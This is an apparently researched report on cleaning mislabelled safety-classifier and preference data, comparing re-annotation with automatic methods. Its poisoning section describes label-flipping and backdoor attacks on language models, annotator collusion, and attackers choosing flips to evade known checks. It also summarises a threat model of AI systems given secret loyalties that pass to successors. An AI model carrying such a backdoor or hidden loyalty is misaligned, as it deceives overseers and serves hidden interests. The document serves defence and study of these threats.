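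If k = 4c and a = c/2, the rule is to keep below 10%, correct above 90% and defer everything in between. Among the 1,500 suspects in the running example, three votes split 2–1 on 720 requests, all of which fall in the middle range. Sending these to the expert would leave 12 errors among the suspects, compared with 156 after a majority vote. But the expert would have to decide nearly half of the cases, so it is probably cheaper to collect a few more ordinary labels first and defer only the disputes that remain.

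*BARS* (2026) combines the two steps in a sequential voting rule with a fixed budget. If the votes don't establish a clear majority within the budget, the rule returns no answer. Several earlier stopping rules return whichever answer is ahead when the budget runs out, however small the lead, which hides the examples that most need expert review.

Disputed examples seem to be the right ones to defer to an adjudicator. In simulations, *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) compared adjudicating disagreements with adjudicating the same number of randomly chosen examples. Adjudicating disagreements gave better results at every budget, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

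Discussing a disputed example can also lead to a different label from a majority vote. For *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), three people classified short texts about grants and split on whether 152 of them described research. They then discussed these texts and agreed on all of them, but their decisions did not always follow the original majority. This agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because the three people could see all the first labels and discussed each text. They also did not review the 499 texts on which they had agreed from the start, where all three could have made the same mistake.

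Experts who work separately often disagree. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found so little agreement between expert adjudicators looking for errors in medical texts that it recommends treating their decisions as one more perspective on the data, not as the truth. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), people reviewed 183 benchmark items twice without seeing the labels, and the two reviews differed on 39. Most of the 183 items were included because at least one AI judge had disputed the label, so they were harder than average.

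Deferring to an expert is worth less if the expert makes mistakes. If the expert is right 90% of the time and k is four times c, those mistakes add an average cost of 0.1 × (c + k), or half of c, to each decision. Deferring is then better than discarding only if the expert's fee is less than the remaining half of c.

### When disagreement is not an error

The main objection to all these rules is that annotators can outvote a label that isn't wrong. Suppose a fifth of annotators sincerely believe that detailed questions about lock-picking are unsafe, and the rest believe they are safe. If the original label came from someone in the minority, a majority of three new annotators will reject it 90% of the time. If annotators are each right 80% of the time, a majority of three will reject a mistaken label exactly as often, so a reviewer can't tell a minority opinion from a mistake by the votes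 alone.

Asking annotators for their reasons might help show whether a disputed label is an error. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VARIERR NLI* for the 500 sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues later reanalysed. Four annotators labelled each pair according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They could choose more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each choice, 1,933 in total. In a later blind review, they judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense. A label counts as an error if no annotator who chose it still accepts their own reason for it.

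One pair consists of a claim that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, followed by a claim that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled the pair "contradiction" but later rejected their own reasoning, even though two colleagues accepted it. The label "neither" remained, because a low minimum price does not determine the maximum.

The 500 pairs initially had 878 different labels between them. If each pair had exactly one right answer, 378 of these labels would have to be wrong. The annotators withdrew 129 labels, while 236 failed a stricter test that required at least two of the other three annotators to accept a reason for the label. Depending on the standard, about a third or nearly two thirds of the surplus labels were errors, and the rest were defensible readings of the same sentences. Most datasets probably contain less legitimate variation, since these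 pairs came from a collection of items that earlier annotators had disagreed on.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested methods for finding the withdrawn labels. Among the 100 labels that the fewest annotators had chosen, 42 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random sample. Ranking labels by how many of their reasons other annotators accepted raised the count to 47, and GPT-4, which also saw the reasons, found 46. Even in the best ranking, someone still stood by 53 of the 100 most doubtful labels, so discarding all 100 would remove more defensible labels than errors.

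The definition of an error isn't perfect, because annotators may give up a sound label after reading other people's reasons or keep defending a bad one. Applying it is also slow. The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, or 20 minutes per pair for all four combined.

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) tried to reduce this cost by having language models both write the reasons and judge them. The models wrote reasons for nearly every possible label, whereas people had supported fewer than two per pair. The models then scored each reason from 0 to 1, and a label counted as an error if all its reasons scored below a threshold. They did much worse than GPT-4 had in the earlier study at finding the labels that people had withdrawn. The best model found 31 errors in its top 100.

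Zuo and colleagues then trained two small language models on the labels and compared their predictions with the answers of 100 crowd workers on other sentence pairs. Removing the errors that people identified made the predictions worse. Removing the errors that language models identified improved the F1 score in all 24 comparisons, but in 23 of them the predictions matched the spread of the crowd's answers less closely.

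The measure of spread, KL divergence, heavily penalises confident predictions when the crowd is split, and removing labels makes the training targets more confident, so this result doesn't show that the people's corrections were bad. A model trained to treat all three labels as equally likely on every pair scored 0.118, where lower is better, while one trained on the original human labels scored 0.170. Because the model that had learned nothing about the pairs scored better, this measure can't show which method finds errors more accurately.

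Differences of values are more common in preference data. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the human labels in HH-RLHF, the dataset with the estimated error rate near 39%, with the choices of eight highly ranked reward models. All eight models contradicted the human label in 7% of cases, and between five and seven did so in another 19%.

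Three people then relabelled 160 of the comparisons and explained their choices. Unlike the original annotators, they could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. Yeh and colleagues used the explanations to sort the unreliable labels by cause.

| Cause | All eight models reject the label, and so do most people | The three people disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Human mistake | 64% | 2% |
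| Question is a matter of taste | 6% | 28% |
| Different criteria, such as directness or caution | 6% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful, wrong or irrelevant | 18% | 4% |

The samples are small, but the contrast is large. A label that every annotator rejects is usually a mistake, while one that splits them hardly ever is. Splits usually reflect what annotators value or how strictly they judge. This suggests correcting labels after unanimous rejection and treating split votes as a different kind of problem.

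Yeh and colleagues followed this approach in their cleaning method. They flipped the labels that all eight models disagreed with, kept most of the contested ones, and removed the harmlessness comparisons where only one to three models agreed with the label, because both responses were often bad. GPT-4o rated a model trained on the cleaned data as good as or better than one trained on the original data for 77 of 100 prompts, though its judgments may resemble those of the reward models that did the cleaning. For new data, Yeh and colleagues recommend letting annotators answer that both responses are bad, so that they don't have to choose arbitrarily. For the 10,000 requests, the equivalent option would be that the answer depends on information the request doesn't give.

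### Keeping the spread of votes

If a split vote reflects a real difference of opinion, maintainers can keep the example and train on the votes themselves. A request that three of five annotators call safe then has the target "60% safe, 40% unsafe". This is called a soft label, while a hard label gives only one class. Training usually minimises −Σ q ln p, where q is the target share for each class and p is the model's predicted probability. This loss is smallest when p equals q, so the model learns to predict how people would vote.

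*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes how hard labels discard minority answers, make a narrow lead look the same as a unanimous vote, and require an outside rule to break ties. After a tie is broken, a model can be marked wrong for choosing an emotion that as many listeners heard as the one in the label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that, where the uncertainty is genuine, the distribution of votes is the correct target and a single label is only an approximation.

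Vote shares are the right training target only for disagreement that would remain if every annotator were paying attention. If annotators make random slips on 20% of requests, the average soft label for a harmless cake recipe will be 80% safe, and the model will learn to assign the recipe a 20% chance of being unsafe because the annotators were careless. Where a request has one right answer, the better target is the probability from Bayes' rule. At the same error rate, a 4–1 vote gives the majority label a probability of 98.5% if both labels were equally likely beforehand.

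*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) measured the benefit of correcting labels separately from the benefit of making them soft. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits whose labels were already reliable, almost all of the improvement came from the soft labels. A comparison with a second set of images suggested that soft labels help more when the images are more ambiguous. For texts labelled by emotion, *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that soft labels improved the match with the spread of votes but could lower the F1 score. Soft labels are therefore better suited to a model that should report how divided people are than to a filter that has to block or allow each request.

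A soft label can represent only the people who voted. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats combining labels as a problem of social choice, the theory of how groups should turn individual preferences into joint decisions. In the lock-picking example, a panel of three random annotators includes nobody from the minority 51% of the time, and its soft label is then identical to a unanimous hard label. Over many similar requests, the minority still gets its one-fifth share of the votes on average, provided that it also makes up a fifth of the annotators.

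If annotators for a safety filter keep disagreeing about lock-picking requests, it may be better for the people responsible for the policy to decide how to label them, explain the decision in the guidelines and have the requests labelled again. This doesn't mean the minority was wrong, but it gives later annotators a standard to apply.

### What deletion removes

Discarding every disputed example removes mostly hard cases, so it is less cautious than it looks. In the earlier example, annotators are right 95% of the time on two thirds of the requests and 50% on the rest. Suppose that 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, and that maintainers discard every request whose label loses a vote of three annotators.

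On the easy requests, this removes 662 of the 667 wrong labels and only about 44 of the 6,000 right ones. On the hard requests, it removes half of the wrong labels and half of the right ones, because the votes there are random. The 3,333 hard requests shrink to about 1,667, and 10% of their labels are still wrong. Their share of the dataset falls from 33% to 22%, so the model gets less training on the requests where it most needs good examples.

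The rule removes minority opinions in the same way, but it removes nearly all of them. Zuo and colleagues warn that filtering by language models could also push out minority perspectives, and suggest keeping low-scoring labels as ambiguous cases for further review. Maintainers can check for both problems by comparing the share of each topic, and of each annotator group's labels, before and after discarding. If requests about medicines make up 8% of the original dataset and 4% of the cleaned one, the rule has probably removed difficult examples along with errors, and an expert should review the discarded medical requests before anyone deletes them permanently.

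## Does re-annotation catch deliberate poisoning?

Re-annotation can expose a poisoned example only if something about it looks wrong to an honest annotator. Sorting poisoned examples by what the annotator sees is therefore more useful here than Zhao and colleagues' classification, which depends on whether an attack changes the label, the content or both.

| Poisoned example | What an honest annotator sees | Effect of blind re-annotation |
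|---|---|---|
| Flipped label on untouched content | An ordinary unsafe request | Contradicts the planted label "safe" |
| Visibly altered content | A request with something out of place, such as an odd phrase | Contradicts the label if it is wrong; otherwise helps only if annotators report what they noticed |
| Harmless-looking content with a correct label | An ordinary request | Confirms the label |

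Flipped labels are the easiest kind of poisoning to catch. Annotators can contradict a planted "safe" label just as they would an accidental one, without knowing that anyone attacked the dataset. At the usual 80% accuracy, a majority of three annotators rejects 90% of flipped labels. This falls to 65% if the attacker chooses borderline requests that annotators label correctly only 60% of the time.

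Flipped preference labels are harder to recognise. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker on preference data is an annotator who changes only the labels. In a dataset that *Whose Gold?* (2026) analyses, two experts comparing the same pair of responses disagreed half the time, so a flipped preference can easily look like a difference of taste.

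People notice crude alterations but often miss subtle ones. In *WaNet* (2021), 40 people who had learned how the attacks worked judged whether photographs of traffic signs were genuine. They were wrong at most 7.7% of the time with older, cruder attacks, but they accepted 38.6% of the photographs altered by a subtler one, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people looked for the one altered image in each group of five and did no better than chance, even after being told what to look for.

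Results for text vary just as widely. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), participants who were shown five texts identified the altered one 97% of the time when the alteration clashed with its surroundings, but only 44% of the time when it read more naturally. On two other sets of natural-looking texts, they did worse than guessing.

All these people were looking for signs of tampering, whereas a re-annotator only has to decide whether a request is safe. Maintainers can also ask annotators whether anything looks out of place, though this will produce many false alarms. If 500 of the 10,000 requests are altered and annotators judge 92% of each kind correctly, they flag 460 altered requests and 760 ordinary ones. But if the same odd phrase turns up in dozens of the flagged requests, a text search will find every other request that contains it, including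 those no annotator has seen.

Re-annotation gives no evidence of poisoning when the label is correct and the content looks harmless. Annotators confirm such a label as often as any other correct one, so their votes don't help distinguish poisoned examples from clean, correctly labelled ones. Suppose 500 of the 9,000 correctly labelled requests are poisoned like this. They make up 5% of the dataset, but 5.5% of the requests whose labels all three annotators confirm, because the review removes other errors. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that some poisoned data survives both filtering and rewriting.

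### When partial detection is enough

Suppose an attacker has planted 500 examples with wrong labels among the 10,000 requests. A screen refers 300 (60%) of the planted examples for re-annotation, and the annotators confirm 90% of those as mislabelled. That removes 270 and leaves 230. The screen missed 200 of these, so better annotators could catch at most 30 more. Under a stricter disagreement rule, where maintainers act only when all three annotators reject a label, they would catch only 51% of the referred examples and leave 346.

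The same detection rates would be quite good for accidental errors. They would reduce 1,000 wrong labels to 460, and if the errors were random, correct labels on similar requests would outweigh most of those 460. But the 230 planted examples may all teach the model the same thing. If each one pairs the same odd phrase with the label "safe", correct labels elsewhere do little to counter it, because the phrase hardly ever appears in clean examples.

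Recent experiments suggest that 230 can be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor at every size, while 100 did not. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

That text had no labels for annotators to check, so the fine-tuning experiments in the same paper are closer to the running example. In one, 50 to 90 poisoned examples made the backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

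Some backdoors need more examples. In *SilentCall* (2026), which studied hidden behaviour in AI agents, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the dataset. Both studies found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, so adding clean data is an unreliable defence. However, Draganov and colleagues found that the success of their attack depended on the share.

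*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Attacks succeeded with 0.5% of the data poisoned, or about 212 comparisons, compared with about 4% in earlier work on a method that uses a reward model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need many of them, but it also cites work in which flipping a small, selected set of existing labels was enough.

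Later training on clean data weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, in some tests almost to nothing. But in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor planted through 0.1% of the pretraining text survived such training and worked more often in larger models.

Maintainers therefore can't know in advance how many poisoned examples can remain without doing harm. Partial detection still forces an attacker to plant more examples. If re-annotation removes 54% of them, an attacker who needs 90 to remain has to plant about 196, and one who needs 750 has to plant about 1,630. To reduce 500 planted examples to about 50, three annotators would have to label every request, not just the suspect ones. Five annotators per request would leave about 29 but require 50,000 new labels.

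Ordinary accuracy tests don't show whether cleaning has removed enough poisoned examples. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), label flipping visibly lowered accuracy on clean test images, but backdoors had little effect on it. On a set of clothing images, backdoors lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points, yet the trigger worked at least 96% of the time in every test.

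### An audit of label-only backdoors

Some backdoors consist entirely of flipped labels, which should be the kind of poisoning people spot best. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) examines one in a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The attack changed 1,500 labels and no images. In one test, the trained model classified more than nine out of ten dogs as cats when the trigger appeared.

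Dey and Islam tested several automatic checks. One compares each photograph's label with the labels of the 20 most similar photographs and treats disagreement as a sign of error. It measures similarity using features, the numbers a neural network computes to describe each photograph. Dey and Islam changed only the network that supplied the features.

They scored the results by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped example looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. These are the scores for the dog-and-cat test.

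| Network that supplied the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| Public image model that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| Same design as the first, trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

A network trained on the poisoned labels learns to place the mislabelled dogs among the cats, where their labels no longer look unusual. The last row shows that the network's design wasn't the problem. That row is only a control, since maintainers with clean labels would have nothing to audit.

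A better detection score did not always lead to a safer model. In the same test, Confident Learning, a standard method, had an AUROC of 0.959, slightly above the 0.951 of a check that compares each photograph with the average of its class. Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 photographs that each method ranked as most suspicious, then retrained the model. The backdoor still worked 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning, but only 25.7% after the class-average check. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but only the top-ranked photographs were deleted, and Confident Learning found far fewer of the flipped labels there.

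Deleting more of the poisoned examples also stopped helping past a point. When the attacker chose label flips to evade one check, that check caught 28% of them and another caught 45%. The models retrained without the caught examples differed by only about two percentage points in how often the backdoor worked, too little to distinguish from chance. This is limited evidence that deletion stops helping in general, because evading the check had already made the attack much weaker.

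More of the attack seemed to survive when the class contained borderline images, meaning those that would pass the neighbour check even with another class's label. Dey and Islam counted these images before running any attack. They found 265 dogs that would pass as "cat" but no trucks that would pass as "deer". Deletion removed the truck-and-deer backdoor completely, while about a quarter of the attack survived in the three tests where the count was above zero. Only one test had a count of zero, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

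The study used no human re-annotators, but its results suggest that people who label a photograph blind have the same advantage as the public image model, because the poisoned labels had no influence on how they see dogs and cats. A model trained on the suspect dataset lacks that advantage, so maintainers shouldn't use one as the screen or as a re-annotator.

Having people review the suspect photographs before deleting them could save good data. At least 1,228 of the 2,728 deleted photographs had clean labels, because the attack flipped only 1,500. Reviewers could also correct the flipped labels, which might weaken the backdoor more than deletion does, but Dey and Islam tested only deletion. Because they knew the trigger, the researchers could measure how often the backdoor worked, but in practice maintainers usually don't know it.

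### Corrupt annotators

An attacker might also recruit or impersonate some of the re-annotators. If 20% of a large pool collude, they form a majority in 10.4% of random panels of three and 5.8% of random panels of five.

Colluders can also get planted labels upheld without a majority when honest annotators make mistakes. If 20% of annotators collude and honest annotators are right 80% of the time, a randomly chosen annotator supports a planted label 36% of the time (20% from colluders and 16% from honest errors). A majority of three then upholds about 30% of planted labels, compared with 10% if everyone is honest. With a panel of five, the figures are 25% and 6%. In the earlier example, this would leave 289 poisoned examples instead of about 230. Once colluders exceed 37.5% of the pool, a randomly chosen annotator is more likely to support a planted label than to reject it, and larger panels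 uphold more planted labels.

These figures depend on random assignment. If annotators can choose tasks, a few colluders could make up most of the panels that review planted examples. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) recommends assigning tasks at random and shuffling the identifiers of both tasks and workers. Without shuffling, colluders could agree on a rule such as answering "safe" to every odd-numbered task. Shuffling is less useful if colluders can recognise the planted examples by their content.

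Simple checks on annotators catch carelessness more easily than sabotage. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), which had eight people label each Reddit post, several prolific workers were not reading the posts, even though they had passed the platform's checks of at least 1,000 earlier tasks and a 98% approval rate. The researchers removed everyone who matched the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time, and had the affected posts labelled again.

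A saboteur could easily pass that test. Suppose there are two classes and the other seven annotators are each right 80% of the time. An equally accurate honest annotator would match their majority on about 78% of requests, and a saboteur who lied about only 5% of requests would still match it on about 74%.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that collusion is especially damaging to methods that assume independent errors. In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) developed a way to find colluders by checking for agreement rates that don't fit the pattern expected of honest annotators. If honest annotators make errors independently, their accuracies determine how often they agree.

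The algorithm uses this difference to split annotators into two groups. The split doesn't show which group is honest, so maintainers have to assume that the larger one is, or know at least one annotator they can trust. In simulations, the algorithm found nearly all the colluders when they gave the true answer on every item they had not agreed to corrupt. But when the colluders imitated the errors of honest annotators and corrupted only a small share of items, it put everyone in a single group.

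Such colluders are hard to find by comparing agreement rates. Two honest annotators who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of requests. Two colluders who label 95% of requests like these honest annotators and always agree on the other 5% agree on 69.6% overall. By a rough calculation, telling these rates apart would take about 3,400 requests that both had labelled. But if the screen refers 1,500 suspects and 300 of them are planted, the colluders agree on 74.4% of the suspects, and about 200 shared requests would be enough.

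Random assignment produces little of that overlap. If 50 annotators split 4,500 labels on the 1,500 suspects, any two will have labelled only about four of the same requests. An algorithm can combine evidence from many pairs, but it would help if maintainers gave all the annotators some requests in common.

Workers who copy answers from the same language model also collude in effect. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) have the maintainers collect answers from a language model too, then measure how far each worker agrees with other workers beyond what the model's answers would explain. On preference data with simulated cheaters, this measure ranked a randomly chosen honest worker above a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for other methods.

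This works well against people who copy or guess. Zhang and colleagues warn that catching workers who first find the right answer and then decide when to cheat may require checking many answers against known labels. A saboteur would probably behave like this, so an expert should recheck some of the labels that the panel upheld, especially on topics an attacker is likely to target. Odd behaviour is a reason to recheck an annotator's labels, but it doesn't prove bad faith. Fleisig and colleagues note that genuine annotators can fail attention checks for innocent reasons.

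### Records of where data came from

Re-annotation is more useful against poisoning when maintainers know who supplied and labelled each example. Suppose all 500 planted examples are among 800 requests from one contractor, and re-annotation confirms 270 of the planted examples as mislabelled. An honest source of the same size, with the usual 10% error rate, would have about 43 confirmed errors. The maintainers can then set aside all 800 requests, which removes the other 230 planted examples along with 300 that the attacker didn't plant. This would also remove any harmless-looking poison from the same contractor, which re-annotation alone can't find. An attacker who spreads the examples over many sources or accounts would be harder to trace.

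Many datasets lack the records needed to check whether particular annotators agree suspiciously often. *Whose Gold?* excluded two preference datasets from its comparison of annotator groups because one had only one annotator per conversation and the other was published with combined scores that didn't show who gave them.

Records also have to be hard to falsify. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, considers attacks by company employees, misaligned AI systems, outsiders such as foreign powers, or some combination of these. Its main concern is that an attacker could give an AI system a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden aim to advance someone's interests, which the system might pursue all the time or only after seeing a password. The note argues that such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human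 experts at AI research, because a disloyal system could then pass its loyalty on to its successors.

The note describes three levels of protection. In Plan A, a company prevents anyone from replacing a deployed model with another, audits its trained models, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. Plan B leaves out the record, and Plan C has only the audits. The author suspects that frontier companies were at Plan C in January 2026, and expects that Plan B won't be enough in the long run.

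Re-annotation fits best into Plan A. Without a complete record, an insider could add examples after the review that no annotator would see. Maintainers can reduce this risk by storing a digital fingerprint of the reviewed dataset and checking that the dataset still matches it just before training. However, a record can't prove that a source is honest, and data from the public web often has no identifiable author. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of origin with audits of both the dataset and the trained model.

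Forethought also suggests restricting access to the details of a company's data filters if attackers could otherwise keep adjusting their data until it passes. Dey and Islam's experiments support this. The check based on class averages did best against an attacker who ignored it, but it found only 1.4% of the flipped labels when the attacker used knowledge of the check to choose which labels to flip. For re-annotation, the details to protect would include which examples are gold questions, how the screen picks suspects and how many votes it takes to overturn a label.

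## How does re-annotation compare with other ways of cleaning data?

Automatic cleaning methods need little more than computing time, because nobody has to label anything again. Most of them look for labels that don't fit the pattern of the rest. Suppose 50 of the 1,500 requests for help breaking into accounts are labelled "safe". The other 1,450 labels suggest that these 50 are wrong. But if an attacker has flipped 800 of the 1,500, the same methods will tend to flag the 700 correct labels instead. Blind re-annotators don't rely on the existing labels, so they can contradict a wrong label as easily when most similar examples are mislabelled as when only a few are.

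### Confident learning

Confident learning compares each label with the prediction of a model that never saw that label. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) describes several versions. One would work like this on the 10,000 requests.

1. Split the requests into four parts. Train a model on three of them, use it to predict the labels of the fourth, and repeat until every request has a prediction.
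2. Set a threshold for each label. The threshold for "safe" is the average probability of "safe" that the model gives to requests labelled "safe", and likewise for "unsafe".
3. Count the requests labelled "safe" whose probability of "unsafe" reaches the "unsafe" threshold, and the reverse. These are probable errors.
4. Scale up the counts to include requests that reached neither threshold. If 5,000 of 8,000 "safe" requests reached a threshold, and 500 of those reached the one for "unsafe", the estimate is that 10% of the 8,000 labels, or 800, are wrong.
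5. Flag the 800 "safe" requests with the lowest probability of "safe", and do the same for "unsafe".

Each class has its own threshold because the model may be more confident about one class than the other. If the thresholds are 90% for "safe" and 70% for "unsafe", a 75% prediction of "unsafe" counts against a "safe" label, but a 75% prediction of "safe" is too low to count against an "unsafe" one.

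The method assumes that the chance of an error depends on the true class, not the individual example, which is false for borderline requests. It also adds little new information, because although held-out predictions stop the model from memorising the label being checked, the model still learned from the same annotators' other labels. If they consistently labelled memos as letters, the model's predictions will repeat that error.

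*Confident Learning* (2019) introduced the method, reported label problems in ImageNet, Amazon Reviews and other standard datasets, and found that cleaning the data improved models. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had people check the flagged labels in ten test sets. According to Healthcare IT News, five online workers voted on whether the original label or the model's label was correct. On average, they confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors. They saw both candidate labels, so the check was not fully blind.

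*Comparing Methods for Automatic Identification of Mislabeled Data* (Sweeney, 2021) reports that the share of flagged labels confirmed as errors ranged from 15% to 89% between datasets, with 73% for a sample of Amazon reviews and 55% for film reviews. The estimated error rate of 3.3% across the ten test sets is a lower limit, because the workers checked only flagged labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning reported in CIFAR-10 did not match the ones people recognised.

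### Neighbour checks

A neighbour check compares an example's label with the labels of the most similar examples. It assumes similar examples share a label, which is often false near the border between classes. For example, a programmer's question about killing a process may resemble several violent requests.

Neighbour checks can bring in outside information if a model trained on other data measures the similarity. In the backdoor audit described earlier, using such a model raised detection from near random to most of the flipped labels. But the check still compares existing labels, so a group of similar examples that are mostly mislabelled will pass.

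Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*, combine a neighbour check with a classifier. They train the classifier on the examples that pass the check, clear any failed examples whose labels match the classifier's predictions, and repeat until they can clear no more. They then correct the labels of the remaining examples with Bayes' rule, multiplying the classifier's probability for each possible true label by the estimated chance that an example with that true label would end up with the observed one.

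Automatic correction was tested on datasets in which 20% of the labels had been made wrong, with the errors concentrated on confusing examples. It reduced the share of wrong labels to 1.7% for clickbait headlines, 6.8% for news topics and 4.0% for CIFAR-10. All three are lower than the 10.4% that a majority vote of three independent re-annotators would leave if each were 80% accurate. So automatic correction can beat mediocre annotators on tasks that are easy for a model to learn.

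On the harder tasks, it barely reduced the error rate. About 20% of labels were still wrong for both source code and CIFAR-100, and 62% of the labels it changed in CIFAR-100 ended up wrong. An earlier neighbour method raised the error rate to at least 32% on both. Maintainers can't tell how cleaning affected their labels without checking a sample of the changes by hand.

### Loss during training

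Models tend to learn the correct labels of typical examples early and memorise wrong labels later, so a wrong label can be easier to detect from the average loss over training than from the final loss. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the existing label. Suppose that p for a mislabelled request is 10%, 20%, 60% and 97% at four points in training. Its final loss is only 0.03, but its average loss is 1.11. For a correct label with probabilities of 80%, 95%, 99% and 99%, the final loss is 0.01 and the average is 0.07.

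In *Loss Knows Best*, Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026) warn that ambiguous or rare examples can have a high loss without being mislabelled, and they use loss only to rank labels for review. They measured loss on surgical videos that the models had not trained on, and averaged it across models saved at different points in training. The AUROC was 0.92 for planted wrong labels, but 0.785 when the researchers had swapped two stages of an operation.

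Pickler and colleagues compared loss-based methods with confident learning in 17 tests on images and tables of numbers. Each method flagged as many labels as the dataset had errors and was scored by the share of errors it missed. The most consistent method averages the model's predicted probabilities over all of training, then takes the logarithm of the ratio between the averages for the most probable other class and the existing label. The table shows the share of errors missed on the four datasets with real labelling errors. The confident learning results are for the best of the eight variants tested.

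| Dataset | Labels wrong | Averaged probabilities | Confident learning | Loss at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, combined labels | 9% | 23% | 30% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 40% | 13% | 16% | 16% |
| Clothing1M | 38% | 28% | 33% | 32% |
| Food-101N | 19% | 35% | 44% | 44% |

No method was best on every dataset. Methods that group examples by how their losses change over time were best on four of the seven tabular datasets, but did badly on several image datasets. Held-out predictions, which confident learning normally uses, gave no consistent advantage. Pickler and colleagues suggest this is because splitting the data leaves each model with less to learn from. With only two classes, the logarithm doesn't affect the ranking, so maintainers of the 10,000 requests could rank them by the average probability of the existing label.

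The benchmark assumes that a specialist then relabels every flagged example perfectly. Pickler and colleagues argue that relabelling mistakes would affect all methods proportionally, provided that the mistakes don't depend on the method. That is doubtful, because a method that flags more of the hard examples sends annotators more of the cases they get wrong. The benchmark also uses the true error rate, which maintainers don't know, to set the number of flagged examples, and it contains no text data.

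Sweeney's thesis reports a small test on pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other. A single annotator relabelled 102 flagged examples from each of three methods without seeing the existing labels. The annotator disagreed with 88% of the labels to which a model had assigned the lowest average probability over training, 55% of those flagged by confident learning, and 10% of those that none of ten simple classifiers had predicted. The comparison is uneven because the first two samples came from the 500 most suspicious examples and the third from about 14,000.

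Removing every flagged example without inspection brought no clear benefit. A model retrained after removing the examples flagged by average probability was right on 75.3% of ordinary test pairs, compared with 78.3% after removing the same number of random examples. When confident learning flagged the examples to remove, accuracy was 35.4%, close to guessing among three labels, so that training run may have failed.

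### Per-example gradients

A gradient shows how each of a model's parameters would have to change to fit one example's label better. Once the model has memorised a wrong label, the gradient is tiny, so its size no longer indicates the error. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* instead uses the gradient's distribution across the parameters to detect wrong labels.

1. For each example, take the absolute value of every entry in the gradient and divide by their sum. The result shows where the change would fall, whatever its size.
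2. Average these profiles over all examples with the same label.
3. Find the other label whose average is most similar to the example's profile, and recompute the gradient as if the example had that label.
4. Flag the example if its profile fits the new label better than it fitted the old one.

A dangerous request labelled "safe" activates the parts of the model that respond to dangerous requests, but the correction computed from its label is typical of safe ones. The resulting profile does not closely match the average for either class, and changing the label to "dangerous" restores the match. The method needs no new labels or further training, but it still computes the class averages from the existing labels.

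In the paper, retraining image models without the flagged examples raised test accuracy in all 22 settings, by 11.6 percentage points on average and by as much as 47. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points. For 11 of the settings, the paper also compares other ways of choosing which examples to remove.

| Examples removed before retraining | Share of removed labels that were wrong | Average test accuracy |
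|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.3% |
| Highest loss at the end of training | 75% | 85.8% |
| Flagged by gradients | 94% | 90.2% |
| Flagged by confident learning | 85% | 90.3% |

Gradients and confident learning tied overall, but they did better on different kinds of errors. Confident learning gave higher accuracy in all six settings where the errors came from people or the web, by 1.2 points on average. Gradients did better in four of the five settings with artificial random errors. Confident learning often removed more examples, so it caught more wrong labels but also discarded some correct ones. It needed about 23 minutes of extra training, while the gradient method took 14 seconds to check 5,000 images.

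Maintainers who train their own model may not need gradients. On three sets of human labels for CIFAR-10, the ordinary loss had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 after two passes through the data. After 40 passes, it fell to between 0.76 and 0.88, while the gradient method still reached 0.96 to 0.97. The gradient method is therefore most useful for a finished model whose earlier versions are gone.

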